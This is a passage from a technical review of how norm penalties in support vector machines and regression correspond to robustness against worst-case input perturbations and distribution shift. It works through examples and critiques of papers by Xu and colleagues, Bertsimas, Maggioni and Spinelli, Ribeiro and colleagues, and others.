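The per-point budget adds 1.2, which is 0.6 for each of the two examples within the adversary's reach. Which examples are within reach depends on w and b, so no fixed multiple of ‖w‖∗ reproduces this loss. The most this budget can add is mc‖w‖∗, which is 1.8 here. Xu and colleagues call the per-point budget pessimistic because of this maximum. The smallest per-point set that contains the total-budget set allows perturbations that add up to mc, so the effective penalty can grow with the number of training examples.

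That comparison holds c fixed. An ordinary SVM also provides some per-point protection. If each of the m training examples can move by at most ε, the movements add up to at most mε, so a penalty coefficient of c protects against movements of up to c/m per point. In the example, this limit is 0.2, and the worst loss is 0.7 + 2.2 = 2.9, below 3.1. With 10,000 training examples and the same c, the limit would be only 0.00006.

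The number is small partly because of how the problem is written. Many programs average the hinge losses instead of summing them. A coefficient of λ in the averaged problem corresponds to c = mλ in the summed one, which covers a budget of λ for each point. A norm penalty with a large enough coefficient can therefore protect against an attacker who alters every input. It does so inefficiently, because it accounts for movement by every example, including those too far from the boundary for the attacker to matter.

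### When the classes are separable

Now suppose the score margins are 3, 2 and 2.5, with the same w and c. The adversary can lower the smallest only to 1.4, so the worst loss is zero, while the penalised loss is 0.6. The adversary raises the loss only after pushing a score margin below 1, whereas the penalty adds c‖w‖∗ whatever the margins are. When all score margins are above 1, the worst loss under a total budget is max(0, 1 − q + c‖w‖∗), where q is the smallest of them. Raising c to 1.4 in this example gives a worst loss of 0.4 and a penalised loss of 1.4.

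The two training problems can also have different solutions. If a hyperplane separates the classes and lies farther than c from every training point, multiplying its w and b by a large enough number brings the worst loss to zero. Every such hyperplane therefore gives a solution to the robust problem. They are not all equally good in the penalised problem, because its penalty grows with the size of w.

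The second half of the proof does not use non-separability, so for an SVM trained on separable data the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst loss, but the bound is no longer exact. Separable training data are common when there are many features, and in the kernel version of the theorem a Gaussian kernel makes any set of distinct points separable.

### What the choice of penalty implies about the noise

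By the theorem, choosing a penalty amounts to choosing N₀. An l2 penalty protects equally in every direction, which suits noise with no preferred direction. An l1 penalty protects against perturbations measured by their largest coordinate. If the errors in feature j have a typical size σⱼ, a natural N₀ is an ellipsoid that is longer in the noisier directions. The penalty is then c√(Σⱼσⱼ²wⱼ²), so weight on a noisier feature increases it more.

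Xu and colleagues apply this to a common preprocessing step, rescaling the features to about the same variance. An l2 penalty on the rescaled data is equivalent to the ellipsoidal penalty on the original data, with σⱼ equal to the spread of feature j. Rescaling therefore amounts to assuming that features that vary widely also have large errors. That may be reasonable for readings from similar sensors, but a feature can vary widely and still be measured precisely.

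They suggest learning the shape of the noise from the data by splitting the training set into two equal halves, treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the direction and size of the differences to choose the norm and the coefficient. They do not test this. They also use the theorem to explain why norm-penalised classifiers often do better than per-point robust ones when the noise is neutral, a pattern they attribute to Trafalis and Gilbert's work. The explanation is that a total budget describes such noise more closely than per-point limits do.

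Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, extended the link between the uncertainty set and the penalty from two-class problems to structured prediction, where the output is an object such as a sequence of labels, one for every word in a sentence. They perturbed the features that the model computes from inputs and outputs. An ellipsoidal uncertainty set again produced a dual-norm penalty, and a polyhedral set produced a penalty that is linear in a transformed version of the weights. On real data, their robust models beat the ordinary ones when the test distribution had drifted from the training distribution.

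The theorem as stated does not cover every useful uncertainty set. For instance, it treats all examples alike, while the spammer in Zhou and colleagues' model can alter only spam.

### How large should the budget be?

Practitioners usually choose the penalty coefficient by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Xu and colleagues offer two ways to instead derive it from what is known about the noise.

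In the first, the perturbations follow a known joint distribution, and the aim is to find the classifier with the smallest l such that its total hinge loss stays below l with probability at least 1 − η. Solving this exactly is generally intractable, but simulating the noise gives a bound c* that the total perturbation size Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ satisfies with probability 1 − η. Whenever the bound holds, the theorem implies that the total hinge loss is at most the penalised loss with c = c*. Minimising that penalised loss therefore minimises an upper bound on l.

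A total budget differs from the chance constraints of Shivaswamy and colleagues, which apply to each example separately. Suppose 100 examples have independent perturbations whose sizes are roughly normal, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.03. Their sum has a 95 percent probability of staying below about 10.5. Covering all 100 examples individually with the same probability requires a budget of about 0.198 for each, or 19.8 in total. A budget for the sum can be smaller because small perturbations of some examples offset large ones of others.

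Even c* can be far too conservative for random noise, because the bound assumes that every perturbation points in the most harmful direction. For images of 784 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each pixel, a typical perturbation has length about 2.8, so the bound allows each score margin to fall by 2.8‖w‖₂. The change in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.1‖w‖₂.

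The second approach is Bayesian. It treats the total perturbation as uncertain, perhaps because the training set combines sources of different quality, and puts a probability distribution on it. The aim is to minimise the worst-case loss averaged over that distribution. Since the penalty c‖w‖∗ is proportional to c, averaging replaces c by its mean. If the total is equally likely to be 4 or 10, the coefficient should be 7. This approach is appealing because engineers may have a rough idea of how noisy their measurements are, whereas few people have prior beliefs about a penalty coefficient. Xu and colleagues do not compare the resulting classifiers with those from cross-validation.

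### Earlier and later results for regression

The connection between penalties and worst-case noise was already known in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) minimised the worst-case error of a least-squares fit when the data are known only within limits. They interpreted the result as Tikhonov regularisation, the classical method of adding a squared-length penalty, and showed how to calculate the penalty coefficient rigorously from the size of the uncertainty.

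The simplest case takes two lines. Let X be the data matrix, with one row per example, let t be the vector of target values, and let β be the weights. An adversary adds a matrix Δ to X, and the square root of the sum of its squared entries is at most λ. The error vector t − Xβ then changes by Δβ, which can be any vector of length up to λ‖β‖₂. The worst choice points along the existing error and lengthens it by the full amount:

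max over Δ of ‖t − (X + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖t − Xβ‖₂ + λ‖β‖₂.

No condition like non-separability is necessary here, because the length of a vector, unlike the hinge loss, has no flat part where small changes leave its value the same.

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), also by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, gives each feature its own budget, so that the errors in feature j across all the examples form a vector of length at most cⱼ. The penalty is then Σⱼcⱼ|βⱼ|. With equal budgets, this is the l1 penalty of the Lasso, a popular regression method that selects features by setting some weights exactly to zero. The result now appears in textbooks, including *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

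Dimitris Bertsimas and his doctoral student Apostolos Fertis at MIT discovered the SVM theorem independently at about the same time. Xu and colleagues credit them with the linear case, based on correspondence from March 2008. The abstract of Fertis's thesis (2009) describes the two discoveries as independent and simultaneous. The thesis also derives the Lasso and other penalised regressions from robust optimisation.

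Regularisation and robustness are not always equivalent. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when they are for linear regression. The table shows some of their cases, with m again the number of examples.

| Loss | What the adversary can change | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the error vector | The whole matrix, with total size (root of the summed squares) at most λ | λ‖β‖₂ |
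| Length of the error vector | Each feature's column, by length at most λ | λ‖β‖₁ |
| Sum of absolute errors | Each example, by at most λ in a chosen norm | mλ‖β‖∗ |
| Largest absolute error | Each example, by at most λ in a chosen norm | λ‖β‖∗ |
| Length of the error vector | Every entry, by at most λ | None |

The third row is the regression counterpart of the per-point budget. Its penalty is exactly m times λ‖β‖∗, because the perturbation adds the full λ‖β‖∗ to every example's loss. In an SVM, the perturbation adds nothing to the loss of examples far on the correct side of the boundary, so the equality doesn't hold.

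In the last row, each example has an l-infinity budget of λ, the kind of limit common in adversarial training. The worst case adds between λ‖β‖₁ and √m λ‖β‖₁, depending on the errors. With 10,000 examples, the upper end is 100 times the lower. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also proved that when the equivalence fails, the robust and penalised problems may share no solution, whatever the penalty's coefficient.

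### Random noise leads to penalties too

A penalty can also arise from non-adversarial noise. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed adding fresh random noise to a neural network's inputs during training. He assumed that the noise is small, with mean zero and the same variance η² in every input, and expanded the network's output as a Taylor series around each clean input.

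Random noise in the inputs adds two terms to the average squared error, to order η². The first is the squared slope of the output with respect to the inputs. The second is the curvature of the output multiplied by the current error. This term has no lower bound, so a training algorithm cannot safely minimise the sum directly. Bishop showed that the curvature term vanishes at the minimum, to the same order, because there the output of a sufficiently flexible network equals the average target for each input. Only the penalty on the slopes remains. For a linear model, the slopes are the weights and the curvature is zero, so random noise adds a penalty proportional to η²‖w‖₂², however large the noise is.

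This is an average-case result. Halving the size of the noise divides the average-case penalty by four but only halves the worst-case penalty ε‖w‖∗, so small random noise adds very little penalty compared with small adversarial noise.

Bertsimas and Ma (2023), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, found the same pattern when they averaged the least-squares loss over all perturbations in an uncertainty set instead of taking the worst. The result is exactly ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared l2 penalty, though the equivalence depends on the geometry of the set. A squared l2 penalty can result from either averaging or a worst case, so its presence in a training objective doesn't show which kind of noise the designer had in mind.

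Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, a master's thesis supervised by Amir Globerson, combined the two ideas. The method replaces each training point with a cloud of Gaussian noise and charges the average hinge loss over the cloud. An adversary chooses the shape of the cloud, subject to a limit σ² on its total variance, and does the most harm by putting all the variance along w. If q is the score margin and s = σ‖w‖₂, the loss for one example is

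(1 − q)Φ((1 − q)/s) + sφ((1 − q)/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. This is a smooth curve slightly above the hinge loss, and it approaches the hinge loss as the cloud shrinks.

For the three examples with score margins 3, 0.5 and −1, and with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and σ = 0.6, the total is about 2.57, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary loss and 3.1 for the total-budget worst case. Nearly all of the increase over the ordinary loss comes from the example at 0.5, because the good and bad draws cancel far from the corner of the hinge. In Ginodi's experiments, the resulting classifiers had no explicit penalty but performed as well as SVMs and sometimes slightly better.

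Ginodi's abstract describes the 2009 theorem as letting an adversary move each point within a ball of fixed radius, but the equality does not hold under this per-point budget. His introduction correctly limits the sum of the perturbation sizes across all points.

### Test points as perturbed training points

Xu and colleagues also apply robustness to ordinary learning, where nobody perturbs the data and the training and test examples come from the same distribution. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, and use this to prove that SVMs are consistent, which means that the error rate converges to the lowest that any classifier could achieve as the training data grows.

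Draw m training examples and m test examples, and pair each test example with an unused training example that has the same label and lies within a distance c. To count the pairs, cut the input space, which the proof takes to be bounded and of dimension d, into boxes with sides of length c/√d. The diagonal of such a box is c, so two examples with the same label in the same box can form a pair. Let T be the number of boxes, counted once for each label. As m grows, the shares of training and test examples in each box converge to the same value. The probability that a fraction λ or more of the test examples remains unpaired is at most

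2^(T+1) · exp(−mλ²/8),

which goes to zero for any fixed c.

A paired test example is a training example that has moved by at most c, so its hinge loss is at most c‖w‖₂ more than that of its partner. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. Counting every unpaired example as an error gives

test error ≤ unpaired fraction + c‖w‖₂ + average training hinge loss.

The rest of the proof lets c shrink towards zero as the data accumulate, slowly enough that the unpaired fraction still vanishes. The remaining steps come from an earlier consistency proof by Ingo Steinwart. The proof also requires a kernel that is smooth and rich enough to approximate any continuous function, since a plain linear classifier may not reach the lowest possible error.

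In the proof, every example can move by c at once, which is the per-point budget that Xu and colleagues criticise elsewhere in the same paper. The proof also uses only the upper bound on the worst loss, not the exact equality. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier's hinge loss changes by at most ‖w‖₂ times the distance moved, so one could prove consistency this way without the theorem on total budgets.

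The proof also provides little information about practical sample sizes. For inputs in a unit square and c = 0.1, there are 450 combinations of box and label, and the probability bound for λ = 0.1 drops below 1 only after about 250,000 examples. In ten dimensions, the same calculation requires more than 10¹⁸ examples. For images with 784 pixels scaled between 0 and 1, even c = 1 gives 28⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Xu and colleagues' example of "slowly enough" is a schedule under which c reaches 0.1 in the unit square after about 10²⁰ examples.

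### Is robustness the reason SVMs generalise?

Xu and colleagues' abstract describes this proof as "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The proof shows only that robustness is sufficient for generalisation in the limit of unlimited data. If robustness is the reason, it should also explain why SVMs generalise from realistic amounts of data, and explain it better than the older account does.

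The older account is the textbook one, in which a penalty on w limits complexity by restricting the learner to a smaller class of classifiers. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, improve the classic error bounds of this kind, which had stood for almost two decades. Suppose that all inputs lie within a distance R of the origin and that the classifier, taken without an offset, keeps every training point on the correct side at a distance of at least θ. With high probability its error on new data is then at most a constant times

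(R/θ)² ln(m)/m.

The bound does not depend on the dimension. They also prove that for some distributions, a classifier whose boundary is at least θ from every training point has an error of that order, so no bound based only on R, θ and m can be much better. If some training points are closer to the boundary than θ, a similar bound holds with extra terms for the fraction of such points.

For a comparison on equal terms, take a later paper by two of the same researchers that works with finite samples. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call an algorithm robust if one can divide the space of labelled examples into K regions so that any example in the same region as a training example has nearly the same loss, within some ε. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between training and test loss is at most

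ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/m).

If every training point is at least γ from the boundary, ε is zero for the error rate, and K is twice the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover the inputs.

Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 and every training point lies at least 0.1 from the decision boundary. The complexity bound depends on (R/θ)² = 100 in any dimension, and with 100,000 examples it gives an error of about 1 percent times the unknown constant. The robustness bound needs at least 20ᵈ balls in d dimensions, so it becomes informative at about 1,100 examples in two dimensions and about 28 trillion in ten. SVMs routinely work with hundreds of features and a few thousand examples, and only the complexity bound comes close to explaining why.

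*Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) also criticises robustness-based bounds as generally loose, because the number of regions can be very large. According to *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), Xu and Mannor acknowledged this disadvantage and posed its improvement as an open problem. The 2022 paper derives tighter bounds, which were exponentially better than the originals in its simulations on common datasets. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that this improvement leaves the role of ε unchanged, and that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm. Xu and Mannor did prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation in the limit, but that form differs from the protection a norm penalty provides.

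Xu and colleagues also support their claim with a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training data perfectly, yet it gives every new input the same label, so its test error is 50 percent on balanced classes. They attribute this to a lack of robustness, because the penalty protects against small changes in the feature space, where even the tiniest change to an input becomes a large one. The complexity account also explains the failure. The m training points become m perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the feature space, so no hyperplane through the origin can separate the classes with a margin θ greater than 1/√m. Then (R/θ)² is at least m, and the bound is useless at any sample size. The example therefore favours neither explanation.

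The explanations of SVM generalisation based on robustness and on a restricted class of classifiers agree in such cases because both start from the distance between the training points and the boundary. If that distance is large, small perturbations cannot change the predicted labels, and the classifier belongs to a restricted class. It is fair to call robustness one reason why SVMs generalise, but the evidence does not show that it is the only one.

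The robustness account has an advantage when the test data come from a different source. The complexity bounds assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. If the test set is instead a copy of the training set with perturbations that add up to at most c, its total hinge loss is at most the total training loss plus c‖w‖∗. This bound holds whatever caused the perturbations and whether or not the training data are separable.

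## Do the guarantees hold for kernel SVMs?

A kernel SVM is a linear classifier in its feature space, so the equivalence between a norm penalty and a total budget holds there too. But the budget there limits how far the mapped examples move, while an attacker changes the inputs. Limits on one imply limits on the other, so a kernel SVM has some guaranteed protection against changed inputs. The guarantee can be very loose, and a published theorem stating that it is exact for a common family of kernels is false.

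### From the input to the feature space

Let Φ(x) be the image of x in the feature space, so that K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) and the score is w·Φ(x) + b. Xu and colleagues let an adversary replace each Φ(xᵢ) with Φ(xᵢ) + Δᵢ, where the lengths ‖Δᵢ‖_H add up to at most c and ‖·‖_H is Euclidean length in the feature space. If no hyperplane in that space separates the classes, the largest total hinge loss the adversary can cause is the loss on the unperturbed data plus c‖w‖_H. The proof is the same as in the linear case.

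To relate this to changes in the input, expand the squared distance between the two images:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖_H² = K(x + δ, x + δ) + K(x, x) − 2K(x + δ, x).

The right side contains only kernel values, so we can compute it without knowing Φ. Suppose it is at most h(‖δ‖₂²), where h is continuous, never decreases and has h(0) = 0. Then an input change δ moves the image by at most √h(‖δ‖₂²). Xu and colleagues use this lemma to get from the feature space back to the inputs. Its condition is weak, since any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs meets it.

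The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2α²)). The width α sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Every input has K(x, x) = 1, so

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖_H = √(2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖₂²/(2α²))).

With α = 1 and an input change of length 0.5, the exponential is about 0.882 and the image moves by about 0.485, so the score can change by at most 0.485‖w‖_H. A point with a score margin of 2 is safe from such a change if ‖w‖_H is below about 4.1.

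The formula never exceeds ‖δ‖₂/α. So if the sizes of the input changes across the training set add up to at most αc, the inputs' images in feature space move by at most c in total, and a penalty of c‖w‖_H protects against that much movement.

Narrow kernels magnify input changes. An input change of 0.5 moves the image in feature space by 1.414 at α = 0.1 and by only 0.248 at α = 2. A wide kernel is not necessarily safer, though, because a smoother function may need a larger w to fit the same labels.

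As its width shrinks towards zero, the Gaussian kernel approaches a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues use this kernel in their example of an SVM that fails to generalise. The lemma does not apply to it. Any change to the input, however small, moves the input's image in feature space by √2, so no continuous h with h(0) = 0 can bound the movement.

### Why the bound works in one direction only

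Every change to an input x moves its image Φ(x) in the feature space, but most movements in the feature space correspond to no input. With a Gaussian kernel, all the images have length 1, so they lie on a sphere in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Inputs with two coordinates trace out a two-dimensional surface on that sphere. A real attacker can only move Φ(x) along this surface, while an adversary in the feature space can push it off the surface in any direction, including directly against w.

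In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claimed that this difference disappears for radial kernels, which depend only on the distance between the two inputs: K(x, x′) = g(‖x − x′‖) with g decreasing. According to the theorem, for every x, every w and every ε > 0,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of w·Φ(x − δ) = max over ‖Δ‖_H ≤ r of w·(Φ(x) − Δ), with r = √(2g(0) − 2g(ε)).

The left side is never larger than the right, by the argument already given. For the reverse inequality, the proof takes a nearly optimal Δ and assumes that some sequence of inputs has images converging to Φ(x) − Δ, on the grounds that the feature space is the completion of the set of images. In fact, the feature space is the completion of the set of all weighted sums of images, and a weighted sum need not lie near the image of any single input.

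Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, refuted the theorem with a two-line counterexample that uses a Gaussian kernel and sets w = Φ(x). The left side is then the largest value of K(x, x − δ), which is 1, at δ = 0. On the right side, the adversary can lengthen Φ(x) by r, which gives 1 + r. With α = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two sides are 1 and 1.485. They trace the error to the assumption that the images of the inputs under Φ come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space, which is impossible when the images all have the same length. They add that the theorem is a standalone result in the appendix and that the original paper's other results are unaffected.

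The counterexample raises the score, whereas an attacker on a positive example wants to lower it. The gap also exists in that direction. With the same w and no offset, an input at distance s from x has a score of exp(−s²/2). An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.12, from 1 to 0.88. The feature-space bound allows a fall of 0.485, about four times as much.

Bounding the slope of the score near the input gives a better estimate. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) does this for kernel classifiers, using the steepest slope in a ball around the input. In the example, the slope within distance 0.5 of x is at most 0.44, so the score can fall by at most 0.22. The length ‖w‖_H also limits the slope. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) calls this method "quick but primitive"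 and derives a significantly tighter bound that can be computed efficiently for some kernels.

### Separable data again

Gaussian kernels also break the non-separability condition. For distinct training points, the matrix of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is invertible. One can therefore solve Σⱼ aⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) = yᵢ for the coefficients aⱼ, whatever the labels are, and w = Σⱼ aⱼΦ(xⱼ) then gives every training example a score margin of exactly 1. As with separable data in the linear case, the penalised loss is then only an upper bound, and the guarantee for changed inputs rests on two inequalities:

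worst loss over input changes ≤ worst loss over feature-space changes ≤ hinge loss + c‖w‖_H,

where the input changes are those that move the images by at most c in total.

For the classifier that SVM training returns, the second inequality is an equality. If all its score margins were above 1, shrinking w and b slightly would reduce the penalty and leave the hinge loss at zero, so training would not have stopped there. At least one score margin is therefore 1 or less, and the adversary can use the whole budget on that example. The looseness in the trained SVM's guarantee thus comes from the first inequality, the step from inputs to features. If the data are separable, some other classifier may still have a smaller worst loss.

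### A robust kernel SVM with closed-form budgets

Maggioni and Spinelli (2025), in *A novel robust optimization model for nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, give each training input its own budget η and work out how far its image can move in feature space. For a Gaussian kernel and an l2 budget, the formula above gives this distance. With d features, an l-infinity budget of η allows an l2 change of up to η√d, so they use η√d in the same formula.

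They also cover polynomial kernels. For K(x, x′) = (x·x′)ᵏ and an l2 budget, their sum simplifies to a radius of

(‖x‖₂ + η)ᵏ − ‖x‖₂ᵏ.

With k = 2 and η = 0.5, an input of length 1 has a radius of 1.25 and an input of length 3 has a radius of 3.25. The same measurement error therefore gives a longer input a larger radius, whereas with a Gaussian kernel the radius is the same for all inputs.

To train the classifier, they write w = Σⱼ yⱼuⱼΦ(xⱼ) and require

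yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b) − rᵢ Σⱼ √K(xⱼ, xⱼ) |uⱼ| ≥ 1 − ξᵢ,

where rᵢ is the radius for example i and ξᵢ its slack. With an l1 penalty on u, this is a linear programme.

Maggioni and Spinelli call this problem equivalent to guarding against every allowed input change, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. It bounds the perturbation's effect on each term of w separately and adds up the bounds, as if one perturbation could line up with every training image at once. The exact worst case in the feature space is rᵢ‖w‖_H, which can be much smaller. For example, with 100 training points so far apart that their images are nearly perpendicular, each with |uⱼ| = 0.1, ‖w‖_H is about 1, while the sum in the constraint is 10. The method is safe, but it is more conservative than the feature-space bound, which is already conservative.

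They tested it on 12 small public datasets, with 96 random splits of each into training and test examples. A final step in both the ordinary and the robust versions shifts the boundary to misclassify as few training points as possible. They tried three norms for the budget on each dataset, which made 36 comparisons, and the robust version had the lower average test error in 33. They write that it had lower error in all 36, but their results table shows narrow losses on heart disease, dermatology and iris data.

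The robust method's gains were mostly small. Error fell from 3.02 to 2.39 percent on one breast cancer dataset and from 20.72 to 20.55 percent on blood donation records. On every dataset, the gain was smaller than the ordinary method's standard deviation across splits. These figures also use whichever norm had the lowest test error, which biases the comparison in favor of the robust method. For five of the 12 datasets, the selected kernel was linear, so those results do not test curved boundaries. The robust method needed little extra computation. On the largest dataset, with 1,055 examples, training took 492 to 498 seconds instead of 485.

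On the breast cancer data, the classifier labelled every malignant tumour benign once the budget η exceeded about a thousandth of the largest standard deviation of any feature. The usable budgets were therefore tiny, and real measurements could easily be off by more. Maggioni and Spinelli recommend low budgets for such problems. All the test inputs were clean, so the experiments measure ordinary accuracy, not resistance to an attacker.

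### Perturbing features on purpose

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, accept the looser feature-space problem because it has an exact solution. They study regression with squared error. Each training image can move by up to r in the feature space, which is a per-point budget. If the target is t and the prediction is w·Φ(x), a perturbation can shift the prediction by any amount up to r‖w‖_H. The worst one pushes it further from the target, so the worst loss is

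(|t − w·Φ(x)| + r‖w‖_H)².

The feature-space loss is convex in w. Training against input changes is also convex in w, but finding the worst input change for a given w is generally intractable. The feature-space loss is an upper bound on the loss for any input change that moves the input's image in feature space by at most r.

For a Gaussian kernel, the guarantee covers input changes of length up to α√(2 ln(2/(2 − r²))), which is about 0.10 when α = 1 and r = 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues print r in place of r² because their derivation drops a square root, and their formula would give 0.32. Using their table to certify a model would therefore overstate its protection.

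The paper's solver uses the fact that, for positive numbers a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1. Applying this to each example turns the loss into a weighted sum of squares. The solver then alternates between updating the weights and solving a weighted kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression in the feature space. Each regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, and a few rounds are usually enough. The paper gives no running times, so its argument that the solver is fast depends on this structure.

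The second advantage they claim is that the penalty adjusts itself to the noise. Expanding the square and averaging over the examples gives

mean squared error + 2r‖w‖_H × (mean absolute error) + r²‖w‖_H².

The middle term grows with the errors, so the penalty gets stronger on noisier data without tuning, whereas in kernel ridge regression the user has to choose the penalty's strength.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a version of this for kernels such as the Gaussian. Let σ be the size of the noise, R the length of the true function in the feature space and m the number of examples. Setting r proportional to 1/√m gives an expected-error bound of order σR/√m. The bound for ridge regression has the same order if its coefficient is set using σ/R, and is otherwise of order (σ² + R²)/√m. With σ = 0.1 and R = 1, the two numerators are 0.1 and 1.01. The bounds apply to the error at the training inputs,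 and they only sketch the extension to new inputs.

The method's automatic setting avoids tuning, and in simulations with a smooth target its error fell about as fast as that of ridge regression tuned by cross-validation. It did worse than tuned ridge regression on a target with jumps. There, the fitted rates for one standard kernel, the Matérn-5/2, imply that 100 times more data would cut the method's error by a factor of about 5.5, compared with 18 for ridge regression.

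They also attacked the inputs of trained models on five regression datasets. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. In each cell, the first figure is for clean inputs and the second for an l-infinity attack of 0.1.

| Dataset | Tuned ridge regression | Feature-space training | Input-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution and mortality | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.49 |
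| Diabetes | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.37 / 0.16 |
| US crime | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.21 |
| Wine quality | 0.38 / −0.17 | 0.39 / 0.06 | 0.38 / −0.15 |
| Abalone age | 0.57 / −0.16 | 0.57 / 0.13 | 0.57 / −0.11 |

Feature-space training with the automatic r matched ridge regression on clean inputs and beat it under attack on all five datasets. A larger fixed r of 0.1 raised the score under attack on the abalone data from 0.13 to 0.30 but lowered the clean score from 0.57 to 0.38. On the crime data, it lowered both scores, to 0.45 clean and 0.36 under attack.

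The comparison with input-space training is harder to interpret. The input-space baseline should resist input attacks because it trains on them, yet it scores almost the same as ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. If so, the baseline's 300 rounds of gradient-based training may have failed to find a robust model, and a better solver could close the gap. The baseline's training budget is also unclear, as it is 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the table.

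*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026) describes input-space adversarial training of kernel classifiers as an open problem and criticises feature-space methods as often too conservative. It proposes minimising a convex upper bound on the loss under input perturbations. For two classes and l-infinity perturbations, the method reduces to ordinary kernel logistic regression when the perturbation budget is zero.

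## What if the whole data distribution may shift?

Spam changes from month to month, and a hospital's new patients may differ from those whose records trained its classifier. In such cases the new inputs come from a different distribution, rather than from moving particular training examples. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses this by choosing the classifier with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all distributions close to the training data. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, this again amounts to a norm penalty.

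### The cheapest way to move a distribution

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability, where the work of each move is the amount moved times the distance it travels.

Suppose three training inputs lie on a line at 0, 2 and 5, each with probability 1/3, and a second distribution has its three inputs at 1, 2 and 7, also with probability 1/3 each. The plan with the smallest average movement takes 0 to 1 and 5 to 7 and leaves 2 in place. Its average movement is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1, so the distance between the two distributions is 1. Sending 0 to 2 and 2 to 1 instead would raise the average to (2 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67. A plan may also split an input. Moving half of the probability from 5 to 11 and leaving everything else in place gives an average movement of 1/6 × 6, which is also 1.

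Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each of the m training examples a probability of 1/m. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q at a distance of at most ρ from P̂. Distributionally robust training of an SVM then means solving

min over (w, b) of max over Q in the ball of E_Q[max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))],

where E_Q is the average under Q.

### A total budget fits inside the ball

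Moving training example i by δᵢ shifts the data distribution by at most ‖δᵢ‖/m, because the example carries a probability of 1/m. Perturbations whose norms sum to at most c therefore produce only data sets within the ball of radius c/m. The ball also contains distributions that split an example's probability among several points, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of the perturbed data sets.

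Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved that the worst expected hinge loss over the ball is

average training hinge loss + ρ‖w‖∗.

It cannot be larger, for the same reason as under a total budget. For the earlier examples with score margins 3, 0.5 and −1 and ‖w‖∗ = 1, a radius of 0.2 gives 2.5/3 + 0.2 ≈ 1.03. This is the 3.1 from a total budget of 0.6, averaged over the three examples.

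Unlike the 2009 theorem on total budgets, this equality also holds for separable data. With score margins of 3, 2 and 2.5, a total budget of 0.6 did no harm. But within the ball of radius 0.2, an adversary can split off 1 percent of the example with margin 2 and move it a distance of 60. The mass moved times the distance is 60/300 = 0.2, which equals the radius. The hinge loss on that fraction rises from 0 to 59, which adds 59/300 ≈ 0.197 to the average. Moving smaller fractions farther brings the increase arbitrarily close to 0.2.

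The proof depends on moving a tiny fraction of inputs very far away, so the theorem requires that inputs can take any value. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a larger convex programme that computes the exact worst case under such limits.

The theorem also covers other convex losses with a bounded slope, with the penalty multiplied by the steepest slope. The paper presents tractability as another advantage over total budgets, stating that no efficient method is known for the total-budget worst case when the data are separable. For a fixed classifier, however, the total loss is convex in the perturbations, so some worst case puts the whole budget on one example, and we can find it by trying each of the m examples in turn.

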